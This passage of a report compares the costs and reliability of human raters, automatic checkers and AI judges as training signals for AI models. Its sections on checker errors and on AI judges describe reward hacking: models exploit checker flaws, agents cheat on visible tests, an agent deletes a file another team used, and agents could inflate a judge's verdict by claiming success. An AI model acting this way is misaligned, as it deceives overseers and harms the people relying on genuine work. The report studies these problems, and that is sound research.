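Asghari and colleagues expect the advantage to grow to 1,000 times at a million judgments, though this is an extrapolation. The advantage would help least where judgments are expensive. A thousandfold saving would cancel the 980-fold rise in cost from a chat comparison to a 27-hour task, but to get it a developer would have to buy a million judgments for $656 million. Even 20,000 judgments would cost $13 million, about 14 times the wages for Llama 2's comparisons.

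The experiment used another reward model, trained on real human choices, in place of human raters. It sometimes chose the worse answer at random, but its choices didn't reflect fatigue or skimming. Asghari and colleagues write that comparisons become too hard for people as answers grow more complex, and they suggest having AI help the raters.

Frequent updates would also be slow with long tasks. Twenty thousand judgments in batches of 64 make about 310 batches. If 64 experts worked at the same time and each judgment took 7.3 hours, each batch would take a working day and all of them would take more than a year. Larger batches would be faster, but the benefit of updating shrinks as the updates get further apart.

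### Tests of the superficial alignment hypothesis

The case for small datasets is strongest if later training mostly changes style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this by training models on growing numbers of examples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy, P, followed a power law in the number of examples, D:

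$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Here b is a constant for each model and task. Each tenfold increase in examples multiplies accuracy by the same factor, so accuracy did not level off within the tested range of up to about 10,000 examples. In mathematics and multi-step questions, most of the improvement in format came within the first 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes continued to fall.

Raghavendra and colleagues also trained one copy of a model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 math problems. On a test of school mathematics, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the math copy got 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time. LIMA's original evaluation also relied on preferences, so it may have measured style more than ability. The researchers did this work at Scale AI, which benefits if developers need more training data, but others can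 check the accuracy figures on public tests.

Style and ability partly overlap. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), making a model set out its answer step by step changed its style but also led to more correct answers.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that critics and supporters disagree partly because nobody had defined the hypothesis precisely. They measure how much information a model still needs for a task:

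$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program P that reaches a score of at least δ on task T when it can use the model θ. The program can contain training examples, changes to the model or a prompt. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many difficult tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

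Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs that work. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. But after pretraining alone, models often needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores, and later training greatly reduced the size needed. These results fit both sides, since pretraining makes the ability reachable, but bringing it out fully takes a lot of further information.

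The measure counts only the finished program, not the work of finding it, so even a short program may take a lot of work to find. It does suggest why 1,000 examples can be more useful than 1,000 comparisons, since a comparison supplies at most one bit and a written answer can supply many. A 151-kilobyte program contains about 1.2 million bits, so specifying it bit by bit with comparisons alone would take about 1.2 million of them. The true requirement could be much lower, because a shorter program may exist.

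### New models, new fields and evaluation

A small dataset may still go out of date as the model changes, and raters then have to judge new outputs. *Llama 2* reports that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when it scores answers unlike those it was trained on. Meta therefore collected raters' comparisons every week, and before each round of training it collected new ones on the latest model's answers.

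Old judgments keep some value. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains a reward model on 60,000 pairs. Of these, 12,000 come with critiques based on human critiques from HelpSteer3, a dataset whose answers came from models available in 2024.

Each new field also needs its own judgments. HelpSteer2 left out programming and languages other than English because its raters weren't qualified to judge them. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), added both, along with science. It contains 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters, with three to five raters judging each one. More than half of the comparisons are in the specialist areas, where raters needed a relevant degree, programming experience or fluency in the language.

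Although the raters were qualified, a reward model trained only on the programming comparisons did poorly on tests of whether code was correct, probably because the instructions had also asked raters to consider comments and coding style.

However, skills can carry over between fields. A reward model trained only on the 8,063 non-English comparisons scored 82.4% on a general test that included mathematics and programming, while one trained on the whole dataset scored 78.5%. On a second test, a model trained only on the English comparisons scored highest.

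The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more pessimistic. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he argues that AI has improved mainly through more and better data, and that each skill requires at least hundreds of experts to write example answers and grading criteria and explain their reasoning. His evidence is mostly job listings and the data industry's revenue, which show that developers buy a lot of expert data but not that they need all of it.

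The number of judgments grows quickly when a developer has to cover many fields and repeat the work. Suppose training needs 1,000 judgments in each of GDPval's 44 occupations, with three raters for each and five rounds of fresh data as the model changes. That makes 660,000 judgments, nearly half of Llama 2's total. At GDPval's $86 each, they would cost $57 million. If skills carry over between fields well enough that ten can stand in for all 44, the cost falls to $13 million. Neither the number of rounds needed nor how well skills carry over is known for work of this kind.

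Developers also need judgments to find out whether training worked. Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA on 1,000 examples but needed about 1,500 human comparisons to test it against five other models. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a website where visitors vote for the better of two chatbot answers. By January 2024, the site had collected an average of about 8,000 votes per model. Volunteers cast those votes for free, but few would spend seven hours on a single vote.

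Better training data cannot reduce this number much, because it depends on statistics. The number of independent comparisons, n, needed to measure a win rate near 50% to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is

$$n = \left(\frac{0.98}{m}\right)^2$$

A margin of error of 5 percentage points requires about 384 comparisons, and a margin of 2 points requires about 2,400, whether the task lasts two minutes or 27 hours. At $656 per comparison, with one rater for each, the 2-point test would cost $1.6 million, and the developer would have to repeat it for each new model.

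## Rewards from automatic checks of the outcome

One judgment of a 27-hour task costs $656, so a training signal that needs no rater is attractive. An outcome-only reward provides one wherever a program, called a checker, can check the result, for example by comparing a model's answer to a math problem with the known answer or by running the model's code against unit tests. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, the reward is appealing because it takes little compute and needs no human annotation, and because many researchers assumed it would be hard for models to game. That assumption has held up less well than the other two claims.

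### From many attempts to one update

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a widely used version of the method, called group relative policy optimization. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used it to train R1. One round of training has five steps:

1. The developer supplies a task that has a checker.
2. The model attempts the task many times. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, give a range from a few attempts to hundreds. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
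3. The checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
4. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group. The result is the attempt's advantage.
5. The algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the advantage of attempt i, out of G attempts, as

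$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where r is the reward and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and two attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or 1.73, and each failing attempt has an advantage of −0.58.

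| Attempts that pass | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success therefore changes the model more than a common one. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. So developers have to find tasks the model can do sometimes but not always. Patel and AJ report that the developers of the open model Qwen used fewer than 4,000 questions in one stage of training, after filtering for questions that were as hard as possible but still within the model's ability.

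Researchers disagree about dividing by the standard deviation. Lambert explains that the division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Without it, a question with one pass in eight would have 44% of the influence of a question with four, instead of 66%. Dropping the division removes this bias but also reduces what the model learns from its rare successes on hard questions.

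### What one more verdict costs

Once a checker is built, grading another attempt takes almost no human time, however long the run, as with the tests in *SWE-Marathon*. People spend their time building the task and its checker, and the developer can spread that time over every attempt.

Automatic checks save a great deal of expert time on long tasks. Suppose a developer has 4,000 tasks of 27 hours each and the model attempts each one 16 times. A single pass requires 64,000 verdicts, which take no expert time if a checker gives them. If experts gave them instead, at 7.3 hours and $656 per verdict, they would need about 467,000 hours, or 225 years of full-time work, and would earn $42 million.

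A reward model also scores outputs without a person, but it needs new human judgments as the language model changes. The correct answer to a math problem doesn't change, so training in fields with such answers can do without raters entirely. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, using only rules that checked its answers, its code and the format of its output. DeepSeek gave the model no human-written reasoning to imitate.

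### One bit from a long run

A pass-or-fail check provides little information for the computing it requires. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares it with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Early in pretraining, the next token could be almost any of 100,000 possibilities, so it can teach the model up to about 16 bits of information. Later, the model can predict most of the text, and each token adds about 3 bits.

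A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt, however many tokens the attempt contains. DeepSeek's R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens for each problem on the AIME mathematics exam, so it gained less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that each attempt at the software tasks METR used to test o3 took about a million tokens. At one bit per million tokens, training on such tasks would provide roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining with the same amount of compute.

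A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit of information on average, and only when the model passes half the time. The average falls to 0.54 bits if the model passes one attempt in eight, and to 0.08 bits if it passes 99% of the time, so turning a fairly reliable model into a very reliable one takes many attempts.

Longer tasks require more tokens for each bit of information. Ord guessed that a task that takes a person about an hour and a half requires a million tokens. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the task's length, a 27-hour task requires 18 million tokens for one bit. Ord cites the writer Steve Newman's point that a model training on month-long projects would learn only one bit a month.

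A human verdict on the same attempt would also carry at most one bit, so the developer loses no information by replacing it with an equally accurate automatic one. But the developer gives up the chance to pay for more detailed feedback. A rater who finds the step that ruined a 145-step run can provide about seven bits. An outcome-only reward treats every step alike because, as Lambert notes, the method gives each token in an attempt the same advantage. If an agent makes a mistake, recovers and passes, training reinforces the mistake along with the recovery. The algorithm can identify which steps helped only by comparing many attempts, so the developer spends less on raters but more on computing.

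At current prices this is usually a good trade. GPT-5 produced a GDPval deliverable for $0.76. If the price rises in proportion to length, a task four times as long might cost about $3 to attempt. Even at a hundred times that price, an attempt would cost less than half as much as an expert's judgment of it. Updating the model costs extra, but a developer who trains on human judgments pays for that too.

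Ord acknowledges that the argument may matter less than one would expect from the numbers, which are upper limits on what a model could learn. Much of the text used in pretraining is of little use, while knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful. A checker could also give partial credit, though Ord doubts that a model could learn more than a few useful bits from it.

Ord guesses that outcome-only training makes models very good at the tasks they train on but improves other abilities less than pretraining did. Epoch AI found some support for this in April 2026. It found faster progress on every measure except a set of unusual machine learning tasks, which allow only five submissions and no outside tools. Developers had not trained for those conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before the suspected change, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.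 Low information per token has not stopped progress on tasks that can be checked automatically, since METR's time horizons grew faster in the year after Ord wrote.

### Work that a checker cannot judge

Checking only the result rewards lucky or careless work as much as good work when both produce the same result. Gupta and Joshi describe a logical reasoning test in which models had to find a general rule and use it to label examples. The checker assessed only the labels, and one model produced them without finding a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In programming, according to Patel and AJ, heavy use of unit tests trains models to pass tests rather than write good code.

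Much work has no automatic checker. Patel and AJ give writing and strategy as examples, since neither has a clear right answer, and developers there use other models as judges. Qualities that nobody checks can also suffer in training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages. To fix this, DeepSeek trained the final R1 on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language. It later used a reward model to make R1 more helpful and less harmful.

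Even the strictest checker depends on a human decision about what to check. Gupta and Joshi note that the proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the problem somebody wanted to solve. A person still has to compare the statement with the problem, but only once per problem rather than once per attempt.

### METR's comparison of tests with human reviewers

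In March 2026, METR published a comparison of automatic and human verdicts on the same code. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects, with an automatic grader that runs tests on each proposed fix. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 fixes for 95 of the problems, written by five AI models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The grader had passed 265 of these fixes. METR included the other 31 to check whether the grader rejected good work, and found that it had done so on only one of 27 problems.

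METR asked the maintainers to review the changes as they would in real life and paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a change. For comparison, METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so their standards were stricter than the projects' had been, or less consistent. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

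After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points lower than the grader's pass rate, compared with 35 points without it. The adjusted figures imply that the grader passed about 58% of the models' attempts and that the maintainers would have accepted about 33%. METR's summary is that roughly half of the passing changes were unfit to merge.

Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which a developer might tolerate. Others passed the tests but broke code elsewhere in the project or failed to fix the problem. The gap was about the same when METR also counted changes that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to acceptance.

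METR lists several reasons for caution:

- **One attempt.** The agents could not revise their work after a review, as a human programmer would. METR doesn't conclude that they were incapable of writing acceptable code, and expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems.
- **Unrealistic reviews.** The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, the problems were old, and some maintainers may have recognized the human-written changes. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which favored the models.
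- **Narrow coverage.** The study used one benchmark and one setup for the agents, and newer models might do better.
- **An uncertain trend.** Human acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's pass rate, but the difference was only weakly significant. It largely disappeared when METR included only models that had been the best available at release.

The human baseline is also uncertain because it rests on only 47 changes. Its 95% range is roughly 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points, large even at the low end. A developer who trained a model on such tests would reward many changes that a maintainer would send back. However, the study measured a benchmark, not a training run, and METR still considers such benchmarks informative.

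### Errors in checkers and models that exploit them

Checkers also misjudge what they do check. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers in mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer but reject 7% to 14% of correct ones on average, often because of notation. For example, a checker that compares text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Unit tests more often make the opposite error and accept faulty programs. When researchers added 80 times as many tests to one set of programming problems, pass rates fell by up to 29%.

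Random errors do surprisingly little harm. A correct attempt earns a reward with probability 1 − n, where n is the share of correct attempts the checker rejects. An incorrect attempt earns one with probability p, the share of incorrect attempts it accepts. The difference is

$$J = 1 - p - n$$

Let J be the share of correct answers that a check passes minus the share of wrong answers that it passes. In a simplified analysis, the model learns at J times the normal speed. If J is zero, the model learns nothing from the check, and if J is negative, training makes the model worse. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which lowers J to 0.2. A small Qwen model still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct rewards. Other models are less robust, and a Llama model of similar size collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards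 on 30% of questions.

Checker errors do far more harm when the model can learn to cause them. When researchers planted a flaw that made a checker accept wrong answers with a certain feature, the model learned to exploit it, and the share of correct answers fell from 86% to under 1%. A similar flaw that worked only half the time had no such effect, because exploiting it gave the model no advantage. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. A checker that is right 99% of the time on existing outputs can therefore still ruin a training run.

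This behavior, which researchers call reward hacking, also appears in finished models. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Cheating spread even when agents saw an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat, and 34% of those agents cheated.

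The widest comparison of models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheated while doing ordinary tasks. The design has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated settings, with five repetitions of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
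|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and its upper end is just below Gemini 4 Neon's rate. Gray Swan also counts behavior other than fooling a checker. In one scenario, for example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using. Gray Swan designed the situations to test for cheating, so the rates don't show how often models cheat in training or in everyday work. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

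### How far better checkers help

The usual reply is that cheating reflects badly built checkers, which developers can improve. Patel and AJ report that Anthropic greatly reduced reward hacking in Claude 4 by improving its training environments, making the reward clearer and monitoring the model. Gray Swan's results also suggest that developers can reduce cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models, at 8.0% to 19.5%, cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates don't show how much of the improvement came from better checkers rather than other changes in training.

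Some flawed checkers do little damage. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, weak unit tests inflated scores during training but did not affect accuracy on new problems.

However, researchers have tested most proposed remedies against only one kind of error, and a remedy for one kind can cause another. When researchers had language models write extra tests to close gaps in existing ones, 62% of the new tests rejected the correct solution. A checker's errors also change as the model improves, so its accuracy measured before training may not hold at the end.

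Someone also has to detect the cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that this usually falls to people or AI judges, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants known loopholes in the tasks so that software can record when an agent uses one. This measures a model's tendency to cheat but won't find loopholes that nobody planted. NIST, the US standards agency, used an AI tool to search records of agent runs for cheating and had people confirm every successful case it reported. NIST warns that the tool may have missed some cases.

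Outcome-only training therefore still needs some human reading, though much less than judging every attempt. If experts read one in a hundred of the 64,000 attempts in the earlier example, they would read 640, at a cost of about $420,000 instead of $42 million. If they recognized every cheat they read, they would find about five examples of a cheat that occurred in 0.8% of attempts, but would have only a 27% chance of finding any examples of a cheat that occurred in 1 attempt in 2,000. Because training can make a rare cheat common, the developer would have to repeat the audit as the model changed.

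## Feedback from AI judges

Developers can use AI feedback in place of a rater's verdict for work that no program can check, such as a legal memo. Researchers call a model in this role an AI judge. It can read almost anything and costs far less than an expert, but it also makes mistakes, and only people can determine how many.

### From human verdicts to AI verdicts

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an Anthropic chatbot to avoid harmful answers without using any human judgments of harm. In their place the researchers wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution. The training had five steps:

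1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a request meant to provoke a harmful reply, such as how to get into a neighbor's wifi.
2. The model criticizes its answer under a principle drawn at random and rewrites it. After four rounds of this, the researchers train a new model on the rewritten answers.
3. The new model writes two answers to each harmful request.
4. The AI judge reads the request, both answers and one principle, and picks A or B. One principle asks for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers record the probability the judge assigns to each letter, so a close call counts as a close call.
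5. A reward model learns from these verdicts, and reinforcement learning then works as it does with human feedback.

The AI judge supplied 182,831 comparisons. At $0.67 each, the price of the two-minute chat comparison, human raters would have cost about $122,000. Using an AI judge also made the rules easier to change. When the model became too preachy, the researchers could rewrite a principle and run the judge again, whereas with human raters they would have had to buy new comparisons.

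People still wrote the principles and 42,496 of the harmful requests, and made 135,296 comparisons of how helpful the answers were. Crowd workers then made another 18,409 comparisons to test the results, and found the new model less harmful than models trained on human judgments of harm, and similarly helpful. The test somewhat favored AI feedback, because Bai and colleagues had told these workers to prefer answers that explained a refusal over evasive ones, while the older human judgments had probably rewarded evasion.

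Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made a more direct comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained the same small Google model twice on each of three tasks, once with human preferences and once with preferences from a larger Google model, PaLM 2 Large. The larger model wrote a short explanation of which answer was better before choosing. Human raters compared both trained models with the same model before reinforcement learning.

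| What the raters found | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summary better than the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful answer better than the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Answer harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The small differences on the first two tasks could be due to chance, and raters who compared the two trained models' summaries side by side chose each model's half the time. The AI labels matched human preferences on 78% of summaries, about as often as people agree with one another. But the researchers had kept only summaries on which the human rater was confident, which inflates the 78% figure.

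Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model, having the AI judge score every new output from 1 to 10. Raters preferred the result to the baseline 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the same judge's verdicts were used to train a reward model. With no reward model to go out of date, there is no need to keep collecting fresh comparisons, but the judge has to run on every output.

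All of this was short text that an ordinary reader can assess. Lee and colleagues still recommended trained human experts as the standard for medicine, law and employment.

### The price of an AI verdict

In 2023 Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper than human ones. They used the price of GPT-4, although PaLM 2 had done the labeling. Each comparison took 830 tokens of input and 61 tokens of explanation. Running it twice, with the answers in opposite orders, would have cost about $0.06, compared with $0.67 for Google's labeling service, which charged by the word. The estimate left out the cost of training raters and of setting up the AI labeling.

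The prices of human and AI feedback have since moved apart. Lambert puts one human preference at $1 to more than $10 in 2026, and one AI preference from a model such as GPT-4o at less than one cent. GPT-4o is an old model, however, and a developer would want a stronger one for difficult work. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic.

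For a long output, the cost depends mainly on how much the judge reads. Suppose it compares two attempts at a 27-hour task, reads 500,000 tokens of files and records, and writes 20,000 tokens of analysis. It does this twice, with the attempts in opposite orders:

$$2 \times (0.5 \times \$8 + 0.02 \times \$40) = \$9.60$$

Having an expert judge such a task costs about $656 in wages, 68 times as much. The table compares this with other cases. All except the first use the price of Claude Fable 5.2.

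| Judgment | Human cost | AI cost | Human cost divided by AI cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short summaries, 2023 | $0.67 | $0.057 | 12 |
| The same, at today's AI price | $0.67 | $0.018 | 37 |
| The same, with 1,000 tokens of reasoning | $0.67 | $0.093 | 7 |
| 27-hour task, 500,000 tokens read twice | $656 | $9.60 | 68 |
| 27-hour task, 18 million tokens read once | $656 | $145 | 4.5 |

The ratio also depends on the choice of model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 for input and $50 for output, which lowers the ratio from 68 to 55. OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Sol are $2 and $10, which raise the ratio to 273.

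The last row assumes that the judge reads the entire record of a run. It is very uncertain because it uses the 18 million tokens that Ord's guess implies for a 27-hour task. It still shows that the saving shrinks if nobody can tell the judge where to look. GPT-6 Astra accepts about a million tokens at a time, so it would have to read the record in 18 parts and might miss a contradiction between two of them.

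Measured costs for shorter runs give similar ratios. Lù and colleagues paid $0.40 to $0.66 per recording for their three best judges with tools. A reviewer who takes 15 minutes at $20 an hour costs $5, or 8 to 12 times as much. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the most accurate judge cost about ten cents per run, while a human review of up to 16 minutes would cost up to $5.33 at that rate. However, their judges received only the last five screenshots, while their human annotators looked at all of them.

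### Accuracy on expert work

The low price of AI judges is most useful where human judgment is most expensive. GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, is the broadest test of AI judges on such work. Patwardhan and colleagues built its automated grader from GPT-5 and compared its choices with those of human experts. The grader agreed with an expert 66% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

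Two judges who flipped coins would agree half the time, so the five-point gap is larger than it sounds. The grader's agreement rate was about three quarters as far above 50% as the experts' rate. If there are no ties and mistakes are independent, as assumed earlier, the grader picks the better deliverable 74% of the time, compared with 82% for an expert, and its verdict carries about 0.18 bits of information instead of 0.33.

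At these rates, a developer could make up for the difference with about two AI verdicts per expert verdict and still save a great deal. But this assumes that the verdicts' errors are independent. Three experts who vote can correct one another's mistakes, while a model asked three times tends to repeat its own. Lambert describes human preferences as noisy with little bias, and AI preferences as consistent but biased. Collecting more data averages out noise but does not reduce bias.

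The 66% also excludes 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader could not handle reliably. Some tasks required the internet or a programming language other than Python, and in others the grader had trouble with fonts or sound. On the rest, agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, so a grader that always chose the human's work would score well on them. A high average can therefore hide poor performance on close comparisons, which are the ones a developer of a leading model cares about.

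Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend using human experts as graders. They report the AI grader's agreement with experts by model, not by task length, so GDPval can't show whether AI judges get worse as work gets longer.

### Accuracy on long agent runs

Sun and colleagues tested 27 models as judges of whether an agent had completed its task. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 89.7% of all runs but only 69.7% of the 284 hard ones, most of which the human annotators had disagreed about. About 70% of the hard runs were failures, so a judge that rejected every run would have scored about the same on them.

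GPT-5.5 did best on the harder half of Lù and colleagues' recordings, averaging 80.9% across successes and failures. It reached 92.6% on the easier half.

J, the measure of learning speed used earlier for automatic checks, is the more useful number for training. For an AI judge, J is the share of successes it accepts minus the share of failures it accepts.

| Judge | Runs | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | J |
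|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All, Sun and colleagues | 91% | 11% | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Hard, Sun and colleagues | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Hard, Sun and colleagues | 99% | 98.5% | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 with tools | Hard, Lù and colleagues | 72% | 10% | 0.62 |

The judges' mistakes weren't random; if they had been, a J of 0.40 would be tolerable. Two thirds of all the errors Sun and colleagues found came from accepting an unfinished task as a success, and this was the most common error for every judge they tested. The judges relied mainly on the agent's own account of what it had done. When the researchers removed the text of the agent's actions and reasoning, 22.7% of verdicts changed and accuracy fell by 7.2 points, but changing which screenshots the judge saw barely affected accuracy.

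A model can learn to cause this kind of error. An agent rewarded by such a judge could raise its score by reporting success more convincingly, without doing the task any better. Automatic checks of the final state don't have this weakness, because they don't depend on what the agent says.

Judges also miss side effects. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a recording in which the agent completed the requested project update but a message went to a company-wide channel. GPT-5.5 rejected it. Across all the recordings with harmful side effects, GPT-5.5 identified the problem as a side effect only 24% of the time, and no other judge got above 13%. These figures understate how many of the recordings the judges rejected, because a judge can reject a recording and still name the wrong problem. But they suggest that an AI verdict is a poor guide to what an agent needs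 to correct.

The obvious remedies helped little or unevenly:

- **Tools.** GPT-5.5 improved from 68.6% to 80.9% when it could search the recording and open the screenshots it chose, though it opened only about 12 per recording. Qwen 3.6 27B fell from 77.6% to 70.4%.
- **More reasoning.** Sun and colleagues found that it helped weak judges by a few points and the best ones hardly at all.
- **Voting.** A majority of the top three judges beat the best single judge by about one point. For 99% of runs at least one judge in the pool was right, but a vote could not identify which one.

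Lambert describes research that sends the hardest items to people and the rest to AI. Finding those items is difficult with agent runs. A developer could send people the runs on which AI judges disagree, but the top judges tend to make the same mistakes, and a run that all of them misjudge in the same way would never reach a person.

### Length, position, style and over-training

Some faults appear in judgments of any length. The best known is position bias, a tendency to favor an answer because it comes first or second. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest version of PaLM 2 did so in 56%. Running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results cancels much of this bias but requires twice as many model calls.

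A preference for length is harder to correct because people share it. The summaries in Lee and colleagues' experiment grew from 132 characters to 164 with AI feedback and to 161 with human feedback. Correcting for length cut the apparent advantage over the baseline by more than half in both cases.

A judge may also give higher scores to text that resembles its own. GDPval's grader, a version of GPT-5, agreed with experts less often on the work of OpenAI's stronger models than on other companies' work. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models favor their own answers. This bias is a problem for developers because their most convenient judge is usually their own latest model.

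Training makes small biases larger. Bai and colleagues found that when they trained their model for too long, it became overly harsh or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its replies to hostile requests. Presumably the reward model had learned to score such phrases highly. They got better behavior by rewriting some principles, drawing on all 16 of them and limiting how confident the judge's verdicts could be. But a person first had to read the replies and notice the problem. That takes a few minutes with a chatbot, but at GDPval's ratio an expert would need 146 hours to review even 20 outputs from a 27-hour task.

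Human feedback doesn't prevent this either. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, models trained on human feedback and models trained on AI feedback both ended summaries with stray periods and spaces, which the researchers deleted before showing the summaries to raters.

### How many human verdicts it takes to check a judge

To find out how accurate a judge is, a developer compares its verdicts with people's on a random sample. The number of human verdicts, n, needed to measure the rate of agreement, a, to within a margin m with 95% confidence is

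$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{m}\right)^2 a(1-a)$$

The table applies this to a judge that agrees with people 66% of the time, like GDPval's grader, and to one that agrees 90% of the time.

| Agreement | Margin | Human verdicts | Cost at $86 each (GDPval) | Cost at $656 each (27-hour task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 5 points | 345 | $30,000 | $226,000 |
| 66% | 2 points | 2,156 | $185,000 | $1.4 million |
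| 90% | 5 points | 139 | $12,000 | $91,000 |
| 90% | 2 points | 865 | $74,000 | $567,000 |

These sums are small compared with the cost of having people do all the judging. In the earlier example of 64,000 attempts at 27-hour tasks, expert verdicts cost $42 million. An AI judge that read each attempt once would cost about $307,000, and checking it to within five points would bring the total to about $533,000.

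Checking the judge costs more if its accuracy varies by field. A separate check in each of GDPval's 44 occupations would take 15,180 verdicts, or about $10 million for 27-hour tasks. That is still a quarter of the cost of using experts throughout, but the checks also go out of date. A judge that is accurate on today's outputs may be less accurate on the next model's, as GDPval's grader was on outputs from stronger OpenAI models.

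To be 95% confident that an AI judge makes a particular serious mistake in fewer than 1% of cases, a developer needs to check about 300 of its judgments against human verdicts and find no such mistake. For 27-hour tasks, those verdicts would cost nearly $200,000.

AI judges save less when the purpose is to measure a model rather than train it. A developer can have the judge compare thousands of outputs, have people compare a random sample of them, and use the sample to correct the judge's average. When the win rate is near 50% and the judge errs equally in both directions, the best correction of this kind still needs a share of the usual human verdicts equal to

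$$4a(1-a)$$

When an AI judge agrees with human graders 90% of the time, 36% of the human comparisons are still needed. At 66% agreement, 90% are still needed, so a grader like GDPval's would reduce the 2,400 human comparisons in a 2-point test by only about a tenth.

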